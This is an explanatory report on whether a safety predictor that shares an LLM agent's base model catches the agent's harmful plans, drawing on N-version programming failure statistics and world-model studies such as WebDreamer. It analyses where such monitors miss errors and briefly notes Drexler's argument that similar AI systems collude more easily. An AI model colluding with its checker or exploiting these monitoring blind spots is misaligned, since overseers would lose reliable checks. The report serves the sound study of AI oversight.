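# Does a consequence predictor built on the planner's own base model catch the planner's mistakes?

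## What is a consequence predictor, and when does it share the planner's base model?

A consequence predictor is a model or program that forecasts what a proposed plan will do before anyone carries it out. The plan usually comes from an AI agent, which is a large language model (a neural network trained on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next) that can use tools to run commands, edit files or operate a website. Some of the most damaging mistakes such agents make look sensible when proposed. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that is setting up a Python project and changes the version of Python that the whole computer relies on. The project now runs, but the package manager and some critical services needed the old version, and the repair may mean reinstalling the system. A check of only whether the command looks acceptable now would probably let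 it through. To catch the mistake, a predictor has to forecast the state of the computer after the command runs.

The planner is the model that proposes the actions. The planner and the predictor can be the same model, and often are. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran their main comparison on four language models and by default used the same model for both roles, so that differences between models would not affect the results. Whether a predictor that shares the planner's model can catch the planner's mistakes depends on where the mistakes come from.

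### Propose, predict, approve

Suppose a company asks an agent to clear its database of customers who have bought nothing for five years. The company must keep its invoices for ten years. The planner proposes a single command that deletes the inactive customers' records, on the assumption that the linked invoices will remain. But the invoice table has a cascade rule, a standard database feature that deletes every invoice linked to a customer record when that record is deleted.

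A system of the kind Chen and colleagues built adds two steps between the proposal and the deletion. The predictor receives the current state of the screen, the candidate action, the user's task, a list of safety policies, the last few steps and the agent's overall plan. It returns a forecast in ordinary language of both the immediate change and the longer-run effect on the task, such as an irreversible obstacle. It also returns a list, $V$, of the policies that the forecast outcome would violate. A fixed rule then computes a risk score $r = \phi(V)$, and the action may go ahead if $r$ is at most $\tau$, a threshold the designers set beforehand. If no candidate action passes, the planner receives the forecast as feedback and tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts.

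In the clean-up, one of the policies would be "keep all invoices for ten years". If the forecast is "removes 1,200 inactive customers and all their invoices", $V$ contains that policy, and a sensible threshold stops the command. If the forecast is "removes 1,200 inactive customers, invoices unaffected", $V$ is empty and the command runs. The scoring rule works correctly in both cases, because its only input is the forecast.

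Other systems use a different approver. In *Osprey* (2025), an agent framework for safety-critical control systems such as accelerators, the agent writes a complete plan before it calls any tool, and human operators approve, edit or reject the individual steps. In *ETA* (2026), a framework for robots and other embodied agents, software outside the model checks each command and dispatches only those it approves. Zhao and colleagues also distinguish advisory forecasts, which the planner may ignore, from a gate, which blocks an action with a bad forecast until the planner revises it.

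Their notation for the forecast itself is compact enough to be useful. A world model, meaning any model that takes a state and an action and predicts the next state, computes

$$W(x, a, P; h) = (\hat{y}, \hat{V}, \hat{e}),$$

where $x$ is the situation and its history, $a$ the proposed action, $P$ the safety rules and $h$ the number of steps ahead. The output consists of a yes-or-no judgement of risk, the rules that the action would break, and a written reason. Nothing in the formula settles what $W$ is. It could be the planner again, or a ten-line script.

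### Drexler's open agency

The idea of splitting one powerful AI system into separate roles owes much to Eric Drexler. Discussions of AI risk had mostly pictured a single agent that forms plans internally, possibly in secret, and then acts on them. In early 2023, Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* proposed instead that generative models produce many candidate plans on request, most of which are discarded. Diverse critics help select among the plans, and other systems carry out the chosen one in small steps, with budgets and schedules, while independent monitors guide its revision. The plans must be written descriptions that other components (and, with caveats, people) can interpret, and a poorly explained plan is a good candidate for rejection. In *Role Architectures*, a follow-up from the same year, Drexler kept the final choice among plans for humans, with AI systems evaluating and explaining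 the options.

Drexler's post names evaluators, but no separate component that forecasts effects. He came closer in a 2018 talk, *Reframing Superintelligence*, which described a predictive model that is not an agent and that a planner could consult before acting. Given a description of an event, the model would predict what people would think of it, but someone would still have to supply the event. A researcher who writes as davidad made the forecaster a separate component in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (December 2022). His draft, which he has since called largely outdated, separates learning a world model from scientific data, planning with that model, and acting. Humans would have to understand the model, and a simulator would test each plan against pessimistic versions of events.

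Davidad's world model is developed separately from the planner, whereas Drexler's roles can share a model. Drexler warned that his architecture describes "roles and relationships, not the systems that fill those roles", and that large general models could perform any or all of them. *Role Architectures* goes further and treats using a single model for every role as an attractive option. But Drexler's original post also calls for "diverse" and "independent" evaluation. If one model both proposes the database command and forecasts its effects, the roles are separate, but it is not obvious in what sense the evaluation is independent.

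### Base models, fine-tuning and families

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts. The first and by far the longest stage of training is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a vast and varied collection that includes web pages, books, program code, database manuals and forum posts. The model learns most of what it knows about the effects of a delete command, for example, during this stage. The model at the end of pretraining is called the base model.

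Fine-tuning is the shorter training that follows, which fits the model to a role such as answering questions politely, operating a computer or forecasting the effects of actions. A developer can make many products by fine-tuning the same base model in different ways. Fine-tuning can be done on a small scale. Chen and colleagues made SafePred-8B, a lightweight predictor, by fine-tuning the existing model Qwen3-8B on about 1,500 examples. They used a method called LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones.

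A model family is a group of models from one developer with a common lineage of data, architecture and training, such as Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3-Max. Members of a family may or may not share a base model, and outsiders often cannot tell because developers do not always publish which base model they used.

### Degrees of sharing

The possible arrangements run from a predictor that has everything in common with the planner to one that contains no language model:

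1. The same session. Having written the delete command, the planner continues in the same conversation and imagines what the command will do. This is self-simulation. Planner and predictor have the same weights and also the same context, meaning all the text in front of the model, including the reasoning that led to the command.
2. The same weights in a fresh session. This is still self-simulation, but a new copy of the model sees only the plan, the table definitions and the policies. The planner's reasoning is gone.
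3. The same base model with different fine-tuning. The developer trains one version to plan and another to forecast. Their weights have moved apart since pretraining, from an identical starting point.
4. Another model of the same family, for example a smaller sibling that checks the larger one. It may have gone through its own pretraining, on much the same data and by much the same methods.
5. Another developer's model. Zhao and colleagues tried this too: they kept Qwen3.5-27B as the planner and brought in Gemini-3.7-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash as predictors. The weights have nothing in common, though developers draw on a good deal of the same public text.
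6. A model trained on records of real outcomes. For databases these could be logs of past deletions, with the number of rows in every table before and after. Such a model learns from what happened, where a language model learns largely from what people wrote.
7. A rules engine or a test run. A program reads the table definitions and lists every table that a cascade would reach, or an engineer runs the command on a copy of the database and counts the invoices that remain.

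The order reflects how much the planner and predictor have in common, not how good the forecasts are. A rules engine covers only the effects that someone wrote rules for, and a test run is only as accurate as the copy it runs on.

Real systems can also fit more than one entry. A developer could start from the planner's own base model and train the predictor on outcome logs. The predictor would then share the planner's pretraining but have a source of correction that the planner lacks. SafePred-8B's 1,500 training examples came from forecasts by Gemini-2.5-Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Max. If it checked a Gemini planner, the two would have different base models from different developers, but the predictor would have learned some of its forecasting from the planner's family.

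### Misconceptions and slips

Saying that a model believes something means here only that it answers and plans as if that thing were true. A misconception is a false belief about how the world works, which the model repeats whenever it is asked. A slip is an error that the model knows enough to avoid and can recognise on a second look. Either can produce the fatal command in the database.

In the slip, the planner opened the table definitions, including the cascade rule, early in the session. Sixty steps later, with its context full of queries about inactive customers, it wrote the delete command without accounting for the rule. If the same model is given the definition and the command side by side in a fresh session and asked what happens to the invoices, it answers that the database will delete them. Its weights already contained the knowledge needed for this prediction, and a cleaner context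 was enough to bring it out.

In the misconception case, the planner considers the cascade rule but misinterprets it as a kind of permission that takes effect only when the delete command contains the word CASCADE. The mistake is understandable, because the command that empties an entire table in the PostgreSQL database system does work that way. For ordinary deletions, the rule in the table definition takes effect automatically. A fresh copy of the model reads the rule in the same definition, sees that the command lacks the word, and predicts that the invoices will stay. Asking it to think harder may well produce a longer explanation of why they are safe, because the error is in the weights that both copies share.

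The boundary between the two kinds of mistake is less clear than the definitions suggest. A model might correctly answer an abstract question about whether cascade rules fire automatically, but still forecast wrongly when the rule is one detail in a forty-step plan. That counts as a slip under the definition, although rereading the whole plan may not fix it. A model that gets the answer right on three attempts out of ten falls somewhere between the two.

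A mistake caused by a missing fact belongs in neither category. If the planner guessed because it hadn't seen the table definitions, any competent predictor that can see them will catch the error, whatever its base model. The remedy is to give the predictor better inputs.

A blind spot is a class of errors that the planner makes and does not notice. These errors can be slips, misconceptions or a mixture. This report is about honest errors, not deliberate concealment by a planner that knows what its plan will do. A candid predictor can still be wrong about the invoices. Drexler's best-developed argument for diversity, in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), addresses concealment instead. He argues that systems with similar histories and objectives find it easier to collude.

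### The case for sharing, and the case against

People build predictors on the planner's base model for two practical reasons. First, plans are full of the planner's abbreviated steps, tool names and unstated assumptions, and a model with the same training is likely to interpret these as the planner used them. A predictor that misreads the plan forecasts the effects of a different plan. Second, forecasting what a subtle sequence of database commands will do takes roughly the knowledge needed to write it, so if the planner is its developer's best model, none of the developer's other models can follow the sequence equally well.

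Sharing a base model also saves money, because the developer pays for pretraining, the expensive stage, only once. *Role Architectures* argues that similar roles in general may need only different prompts, and that where roles differ enough to need fine-tuning, the developer can spread the cost over many copies. Sharing lowers the cost of building the predictor but not of running it. *DreamGuard* (2026) points out that having a language model reason ahead about each action can be costly, and this applies whichever developer's model does the reasoning.

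The case against sharing a base model is that the predictor may have the same false beliefs as the planner. The planner wrote the delete command because it misunderstood one aspect of how databases behave, and a predictor built on the same base model starts with the same misunderstanding. Fine-tuning it to forecast might correct the error, but only if the training examples cover cascade rules or something close enough for the correction to carry over. Otherwise the predictor's advantages won't protect the invoices, because it will understand the plan and reason about it as well as the planner did but still forecast the outcome the planner expected. How often this happens depends on how many of a planner's harmful errors come from misconceptions, and switching to another available model would help only to the extent that it doesn't share them.

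## How much does a check lose when the checker makes the same mistakes?

A harmful plan gets through when the planner proposes it and the predictor then forecasts that no harm will follow. Let $e$ be the share of the planner's plans that are harmful, and $m$ the share of those harmful plans that the predictor passes. Out of all plans, the share that is both harmful and approved is

$$P(\text{harmful and passed}) = e \times m.$$

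This holds by the definition of $m$, whatever the two models have in common. But $m$, the conditional miss rate, is hard to estimate because it is the predictor's miss rate on the harmful plans that this particular planner writes. A developer may only have the predictor's ordinary miss rate, measured on harmful plans from elsewhere, such as a benchmark or tests that engineers wrote. The two rates agree only if the models err independently, meaning that learning that the planner got a case wrong doesn't change the odds that the predictor gets it wrong too. That is unlikely when they share a base model, because some of the planner's harmful plans involve things the base model gets wrong.

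### A thousand plans

Take an example with invented numbers. A planner writes 1,000 plans, of which 50 are harmful. Thirty of the 50 come from misconceptions, like the one about cascade rules, and the other 20 from slips. Three predictors check all of them:

| Predictor | Misconceptions passed (of 30) | Slips passed (of 20) | Harmful plans passed | Conditional miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same base model as the planner | 27 (90%) | 2 (10%) | 29 | 58% |
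| Another model family | 12 (40%) | 4 (20%) | 16 | 32% |
| Independent of the planner | 3 (10%) | 2 (10%) | 5 | 10% |

The same-base predictor catches slips better than the predictor from another family, but it lets through nearly twice as many harmful plans. If its developer had measured a 10% miss rate on harmful plans from a different source and applied that rate here, they would have expected 5 harmful plans to pass, but 29 would. The check is still useful because it stops 21 harmful plans that would otherwise have run.

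The other family's predictor could get much worse before the same-base one became the better choice. It passes 16 harmful plans and the same-base predictor passes 29, so both of its miss rates could rise by a factor of 1.8, to about 73% on misconceptions and 36% on slips, before the two were equal. If it sometimes misread the planner's shorthand and so passed plans it would have stopped, it would have to do this with 13 of the 34 harmful plans it now catches, or 38%, to lose its lead.

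The result depends heavily on the mix of mistakes, though. If a share $s$ of the harmful plans comes from misconceptions, the same-base predictor misses $0.1 + 0.8s$ of all harmful plans and the other family's predictor misses $0.2 + 0.2s$. The two are equal at $s = 1/6$. With 8 or fewer misconceptions among the 50 harmful plans, the same-base predictor misses fewer plans overall because it catches more slips. The result also depends on the same-base predictor missing 90% of misconceptions. If it missed only half of the 30 misconceptions, it would pass 17 harmful plans, one more than the other predictor.

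Miss rates are also comparable only at the same false-alarm rate. A predictor that rejects every plan has a miss rate of zero. Each percentage point of false alarms blocks about 10 of the 950 harmless plans.

### Why separate development does not give independent errors

The third row of the table is harder to achieve than it looks. Engineers had this problem with N-version programming, a technique from the late 1970s in which several teams write the same program separately and the majority answer is used. They hoped that separate teams would make unrelated mistakes.

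The mathematics is easiest with two versions arranged so that the system fails only if both do. Examples are a nuclear plant with two protection channels, either of which can shut the reactor down, and a planner with a predictor that can block its plans.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, treated writing a program as drawing one at random from all the programs that programmers might have written to the same specification. Let $\theta(x)$ be the probability that a program drawn this way fails on case $x$. It measures how difficult the case is. Now draw two programs separately. On any given case neither draw affects the other, so both fail with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Nobody knows in advance which case will come up, so the next step is to average over cases, weighting each by how often it occurs:

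$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta(X)^2] = E[\theta(X)]^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta(X)).$$

The last step uses the definition of variance. The first term is the probability that both programs fail if their failures are independent, and the second can't be negative. Two programs therefore fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, unless every case is equally difficult, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications. They illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.26 instead of 0.25.

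Dividing by $E[\theta]$ gives the conditional miss rate of a checker developed in the same way as the thing it checks:

$$m = E[\theta] + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\theta)}{E[\theta]}.$$

The second term can be far larger than the first. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), a review of these models, gives the example of a toy program with five possible inputs. One input makes up 99% of use and never causes a failure. The other four are rare, with difficulties between 0.1 and 0.7. A randomly drawn version fails 0.58% of the time, so if two versions failed independently, they would fail together about 0.003% of the time. They actually fail together 0.37% of the time. Once one version has failed, the other has a 64% chance of failing too, because the first failure is strong evidence that the input was one of the hard ones.

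The same reasoning applies to a predictor from a developer unconnected to the planner's. If the planner has misunderstood what a command does, the command is probably one that models tend to misunderstand. Making both models more accurate doesn't remove the effect, because it depends on how unevenly the remaining errors are spread. In a hypothetical population of programs that Eckhardt and Lee analyzed, five voting versions failed about a hundred times less often than a single version. If the versions had failed independently, the vote would have failed more than a hundred thousand times less often.

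Adding more checkers can make errors more likely. If 60% of all possible versions fail on some input, a majority vote of many versions will fail on it more often than a single version does. A panel of predictors that decides by majority has the same weakness on any question that most models get wrong.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how much difficulty varies in practice. In 1986 Knight and Leveson tested independence directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification to read simulated radar data, check fifteen mostly geometric conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson told them not to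 discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each so that testing would not remove the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a well-tested reference program. A discrepancy in any of the 241 output values counted as a failure.

Six of Knight and Leveson's programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of them. Shape of Code's blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that about 127 inputs would have caused joint failures if the programs had failed independently. Knight and Leveson's result was 100.51 standard deviations above the prediction under independence, and 2.33 would have been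 enough to reject independence at the 99% level. A common education at one university doesn't explain this, because every shared fault they had found appeared in programs from both universities.

Some of the faults Knight and Leveson describe resemble slips or misconceptions. In one program, the programmer typed the wrong index in a function call, a mistake that other programs need not share. Four programmers, however, assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision. Others forgot one of the two ways in which three points can lie on a line. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs, and Knight and Leveson suggested that shared faults may reflect typical human misconceptions that ordinary testing doesn't easily expose. The evidence is weaker than the analogy suggests,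 because the cosine mistake made more than one program fail on the same input only eight times in a million.

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, one of the originators of N-version programming, and several of his former students disputed the result. They objected that the experiment had used students as programmers, a small problem, too little testing and loose rules for keeping the programmers apart. They pointed to their own experiment with six programs in six languages, which had turned up few identical faults. Nearly five years after first presenting their results, Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They wrote that UCLA had published no failure rates from its experiment, and so the experiment could not have tested independence. Counting identical faults is also not enough, because many of Knight and Leveson's programs had failed on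 the same inputs through faults that looked unrelated. Meanwhile, a NASA-led group that included one of the critics had analysed 20 programs written by a method close to UCLA's and had also rejected independence. That answers the criticism of the method fairly well, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be in other kinds of software. Knight and Leveson had said from the start that their conclusion applied to their own problem.

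Mark Joseph, one of the former students, objected that the experiment counted a joint failure even when the programs gave different wrong answers, which a vote would expose. Knight and Leveson replied that a system with no majority has still failed to do its job, which is right for a flight computer. The objection has more force for plan checking, because some wrong forecasts stop the plan, such as a forecast that a delete command will wipe the entire customer table when it won't. Only a wrong forecast that makes the plan look safe lets harm through, so a count of all joint errors overstates what a check on plans would miss.

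Redundancy still helped on average in the experiment, with single programs failing on 0.07% of inputs and majority votes of three programs failing on 0.004%. However, some groups of three did worse than some single programs.

### Checkers developed by a different method

If two versions come from the same process, Eckhardt and Lee's variance term is unavoidable. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allowed the processes to differ. One team might have to use another programming language or another way of testing. Each method now has its own difficulty function, $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, and

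$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B).$$

When the methods are the same, the covariance equals the variance in Eckhardt and Lee's formula. When they differ, it can be smaller, and it is negative if the cases that are hard under method A tend to be easy under method B. Two versions built with such methods would fail together less often than if they failed independently. Littlewood and Miller calculated a positive covariance from Knight and Leveson's data and a negative one from an experiment in which researchers had planted errors. Littlewood and colleagues call the second case rather contrived and think positive values are more likely in practice.

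For planners and predictors, the two methods could be two developers' ways of building a model, with different data and training. Does mixing them always help? Since $(\theta_A - \theta_B)^2$ is never negative,

$$E[\theta_A\theta_B] \le \tfrac{1}{2}\left(E[\theta_A^2] + E[\theta_B^2]\right),$$

so a mixed pair does at least as well as the average of the two unmixed pairs. It can still do worse than the better of them. If method B is poor enough, its versions will fail on many of A's hard cases simply because they fail on so much. The break-even point in the thousand plans is an instance of this. The reverse can happen too: Littlewood and colleagues point out that two methods which are each inferior, but which have different weaknesses, can make a better pair than the two best methods. The most accurate model on the market is therefore not automatically the best predictor for a given planner.

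### Shared difficulty and shared weights

Both models assume that the two versions are separate draws, so on any given case, whether one fails is independent of whether the other does. Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, call this the independent sampling assumption and study what happens when it doesn't hold, for example because two teams learned from the same textbooks or received the same corrections to the specification. They found that complete separation isn't always best, because something the teams have in common may make each version less likely to fail, while making it more likely that if one fails the other does too. The reliability of the pair depends on both effects. A predictor that shares the planner's base model faces the same trade-off.

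A shared base model is a much larger common influence than a shared textbook. Pretraining is partly random, so two models pretrained from different random starting points or on different samples of text end up with different weights and can hold different false beliefs. A planner and a predictor fine-tuned from one base model start with the same weights and any false beliefs that came with them.

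The effect can be separated from difficulty. Write $W$ for the weights that a pretraining run happens to produce. Let $a(x, W)$ be the probability that a planner fine-tuned from $W$ errs on case $x$, let $b(x, W)$ be the same for the predictor, and let $\theta_A(x)$ and $\theta_B(x)$ be the averages of these over possible pretraining runs. If the two fine-tunings are separate, then

$$P(\text{both err}) = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B) + E_X\!\left[\mathrm{Cov}_W(a, b)\right].$$

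The first term is coincidence and the second is shared difficulty, as in Littlewood and Miller. The third is what the check loses because the planner and predictor share weights. It vanishes when they come from independent pretraining runs, though it can return if one learned from the other's output.

Suppose that half of all pretraining runs produce a base model with the false belief about cascade rules, and that every model fine-tuned from such a base has it too. A planner and a predictor from separate runs are both wrong a quarter of the time, compared with half the time if they come from the same run. The extra quarter is due to shared weights, and using a different base model for the predictor removes it. Now suppose instead that nearly all public text about cascade rules is wrong, so that every run produces the false belief. The planner and predictor are then always both wrong, even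 if the predictor is built on another developer's model. To catch the mistake, the predictor would need some other source of information, such as records of real deletions.

The formula describes averages over models that might have been trained. A company with one planner and one candidate predictor has to find out how often that particular pair fails together, which may be more or less often than the average. But Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* argues that, at the extremely low failure rates required of life-critical software, no experiment can justify the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently.

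Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, which gives some evidence on how the two causes compare. They gave the original specification to AI coding agents running models from several developers, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 acceptance tests. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. The main cause was a single geometrical mistake that many programs shared. They calculated the circle that passes through three points, but the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them.

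Shared weights can't account for all of this, because agents from different developers made the same mistake. Ron and colleagues compared every pair of programs in which both had failed at least once. Both programs failed on exactly the same inputs in 34 of 52 pairs (65%) written by the same coding agent and 87 of 158 pairs (55%) written by different agents. The gap is small, but the study used one specification with one dominant mistake, so it could be larger or smaller elsewhere. Writing a program is also a different task from forecasting what a plan will do. OpenAI's Codex was the only one of the five agents whose accepted programs never failed. Comparison with a Codex program would have exposed the circle mistake in any other agent's program that had it, while many pairings of the other agents would have missed it.

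## How does a model simulate the effects of its own actions, and how accurate is it?

The most direct way to get a forecast is to prompt the planner for one. Hao and colleagues introduced an early version of this method, Reasoning via Planning, in 2023. *LLM-Based World Models Can Make Decisions Solely, But Rigorous Evaluations are Needed* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with toy blocks. The language model receives a description of the blocks (A is on B, and C is beside them) and an action (move A onto C), and it writes out the resulting state. A search algorithm uses the predicted states to compare sequences of actions and choose one. The model's general knowledge replaces a hand-programmed simulator.

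Blocks obey a handful of rules and every move can be undone. Websites are harder on both counts.

### Forecasting the next web page

An agent that wants to compare several routes through a website could try each one and go back. That works on a test copy that engineers can reset, but on a live shop one of the routes may place an order. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, built WebDreamer, an agent that predicts the result of each action instead of trying it. It repeats five steps:

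1. The model receives a screenshot of the page and proposes several candidate actions, such as clicking "Electronics", clicking "Office Products" or typing "Disk" into the search box.
2. A second prompt has the model drop the candidates that are very unlikely to help.
3. For each remaining candidate, the model describes what will change on the page. To look further ahead, it proposes a follow-up action on the predicted page, describes the result of that, and continues to a chosen depth $H$.
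4. The model scores each predicted course of events: 1 if it completes the task, 0.5 if it is on the right track and 0 if it is wrong. WebDreamer generates several predictions for each candidate and averages the scores.
5. The agent carries out the candidate with the highest average, takes a new screenshot and starts again.

If $o$ is the current page and $A'$ the set of candidates left after step 2, the agent chooses

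$$a = \arg\max_{a \in A'} \mathrm{score}(\mathrm{sim}(o, a)).$$

In the main configuration, OpenAI's GPT-4o filled every role, with a separate prompt for each step, so it simulated the effects of its own actions. The scoring prompt includes a warning that the predicted changes may not match the real website and that an unreasonable prediction probably means failure. This warning is the only protection against a bad prediction, and it depends on GPT-4o recognising its own prediction as unreasonable.

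Gu and colleagues compared WebDreamer with a reactive agent, which acts without simulating, and with tree search, which tries actions for real and backtracks. They used three benchmarks, and tree search could run only on VisualWebArena, whose websites they could reset. They also replaced GPT-4o as the simulator with other models. These are the percentages of tasks completed:

| Simulator | VisualWebArena (233 tasks) | Online-Mind2Web (100 tasks) | Mind2Web-Live (104 tasks) |
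|---|---|---|---|
| None (reactive agent) | 17.6 | 26.0 | 20.2 |
| None (tree search) | 26.2 | not possible | not possible |
| GPT-4o | 23.6 | 37.0 | 25.0 |
| Dreamer-7B | 21.9 | 35.0 | 24.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 21.0 | 31.0 | 18.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 17.2 | 31.0 | 19.2 |

GPT-4o's simulations helped on all three benchmarks, though the gains amount to about 14, 11 and 5 extra tasks. When Gu and colleagues removed the forecasts (step 3) on the shopping tasks, so that GPT-4o scored the candidate actions directly, most of the gain disappeared. Some of the information GPT-4o has about websites seems to affect its choices only when it has to write out what will happen. One would expect a second look to catch mistakes in this way.

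Forecasting takes time. On VisualWebArena's three sites, the reactive agent needed 68 to 88 seconds per task, WebDreamer 179 to 234, and tree search 749 to 972. WebDreamer took hardly more actions than the reactive agent, so it spent most of the added time generating and scoring forecasts.

WebDreamer did best when it simulated one step ahead ($H = 1$), and its advantage over the reactive agent shrank at two and three steps. GPT-4o tended to propose follow-up actions that seemed useful for the task but weren't available on the page it had just predicted. After two or three such steps, every candidate looked promising and the scores no longer separated them, which is a serious weakness in a predictor meant to find the bad plan among plausible ones.

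Dreamer-7B is a smaller model trained to simulate websites. Gu and colleagues had a program perform 3.1 million mostly random actions on web pages and save a screenshot before and after each one. Alibaba's Qwen2-VL-72B described each change in words, and the much smaller Qwen2-VL-7B was trained to predict that description from only the first screenshot and the action. The training added between 4.0 and 4.8 percentage points to the agent's success rate and brought the small model within two points of GPT-4o. Without the training, using Qwen2-VL-7B as the simulator didn't improve the agent's success rate on two of the three benchmarks.

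They also tested the simulators more directly, on 279 pairs of a correct action and an incorrect one. Forecasts by GPT-4o led to the right ranking in 87.1% of the pairs and forecasts by Dreamer-7B in 88.5%, a difference of four pairs. The test counts ties as correct, which inflates both figures. A simulator whose forecasts always earned the same score would get 100%.

WebDreamer shows that self-simulation can improve an agent's choices, but not that it catches the agent's mistakes. Gu and colleagues counted completed tasks and did not measure how often GPT-4o, as simulator, missed the mistakes it made as planner. Their table compares a simulator that shares the planner's model with simulators from another family, but GPT-4o and the Qwen models also differ in ability, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of sharing a model.

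### Training the model to look ahead

WebDreamer used GPT-4o without further training, but more recent agents train the model that makes the forecasts. In *Cogito, Ergo Ludo*, Wang, Wu and Xu (2025) had a small Qwen model play Minesweeper, Frozen Lake and Sokoban without telling it the rules. The model predicts the next state of the game and the reward for each possible move, then makes the move with the best forecast. From time to time it reads the record of a finished game and rewrites its own list of rules, which goes into the prompt for later forecasts. The results of the games are also used to adjust its weights. At its best the agent won 54% of Minesweeper games, compared with 26% for a version that had the true rules but no training. Without the rule-writing step, the success rate hardly rose during training. The agent can't hold a false belief about a game for long because the next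 few games contradict it. Losing a game does no harm, but an agent that learned a database's cascade rules this way would have to delete some invoices to find out what else was deleted with them.

In *Internalizing the Future* (2026), Zhang, Zhou and colleagues trained a single model to forecast the results of its own plan before each decision. The model writes a short account of what will happen under the plan, then estimates the probability $q$ that the plan will succeed. They first tried fine-tuning the model on examples that contain such passages. The model learned to write passages that looked like foresight, but their content was poorly grounded and sometimes misleading, a problem they call the format-capability gap.

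Their remedy was an earlier and larger stage of training on records of past tasks, into which they had inserted summaries of what happened next. After that came reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. One of the rewards is for calibration:

$$R = I - (q - I)^2,$$

where $I$ is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. A model that writes $q = 0.9$ earns 0.99 when it succeeds and loses 0.81 when it fails. Had it written $q = 0.1$ before failing, it would have lost only 0.01. A second reward checks whether the milestones in the forecast turned up in the actual run. Zhang and colleagues report better results than other training methods on search and mathematics tasks.

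Their first attempt, which failed, is relevant to any predictor made by fine-tuning the planner's base model. A few thousand example forecasts may teach the model to write in the style of a careful risk assessment without teaching it anything new about consequences, and a human approver would find it hard to tell the difference. The experiment used a model with only two billion parameters, so a large base model, which knows more to begin with, might have less of this problem.

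### How often the predicted state is right

An agent's success rate depends on much besides its forecasts, so researchers also test forecasts on their own. They give a model a state and an action and compare its predicted next state with the real one. Ruoyao Wang and colleagues built an early test of this kind, ByteSized32-State-Prediction, in 2024 from a large set of recorded moves in text games. According to *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of text world models, the test checks whether each predicted property of each object exactly matches the real one. Even the strongest models of the time got only modest scores on non-trivial changes. They had particular trouble with arithmetic and with changes caused by the environment's own workings rather than by the player's action. The loss of invoices through a cascade rule resembles these environment-driven changes.

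The survey also reports, as one of the field's most consistent findings, that prompted models perform much worse than fine-tuned ones. An ordinary planner simulating its own actions belongs to the weaker, prompted group.

Newer tests are closer to the work of real agents. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trains models to predict what an agent will see next in seven domains, including terminals, websites, Android phones and desktop computers. Exact matching doesn't suit free text, so *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) uses a judge that compares the prediction with the real outcome and decides whether it captures what the action did. The judge marks a prediction wrong if it adds events that didn't happen, which prompted models tend to do. In *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (2026), a method that generated too many imagined details of the future did consistently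 worse than a plain prompt, and the best of the existing methods looked up similar cases in past records. In plan checking, though, an invented harm causes only a false alarm.

Some errors come from the prompt and not from the model. Let $s_t$ be the full state of the environment, $a_t$ the action and $o_{t+1}$ what the agent sees next. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) writes the true distribution of outcomes as

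$$P(o_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) = \int \Omega(o_{t+1} \mid s_{t+1})\, T(ds_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

The environment moves to a new state according to $T$ and then reveals part of it according to $\Omega$. The predictor receives only $c(s_t)$, a text that a person or program has prepared from $s_t$, and the full state of a real system may be far too large to fit in the predictor's input. If $c(s_t)$ leaves out the table definitions, switching models won't help, but a predictor that can open files and run queries before it answers could look them up.

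High average accuracy may still not be enough because, as Yang and colleagues point out, errors accumulate over several steps. If each step were right 95% of the time, independently of the others, a 20-step forecast would be entirely right only 36% of the time. But when they had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini simulate 31 text environments, the number of steps only weakly predicted difficulty, and a few key steps mattered much more. One of their tasks was close to plan checking, because the model had to determine whether a given policy would achieve its goal. GPT-4o did much better than GPT-4o-mini on all the main tasks, especially where they required scientific knowledge.

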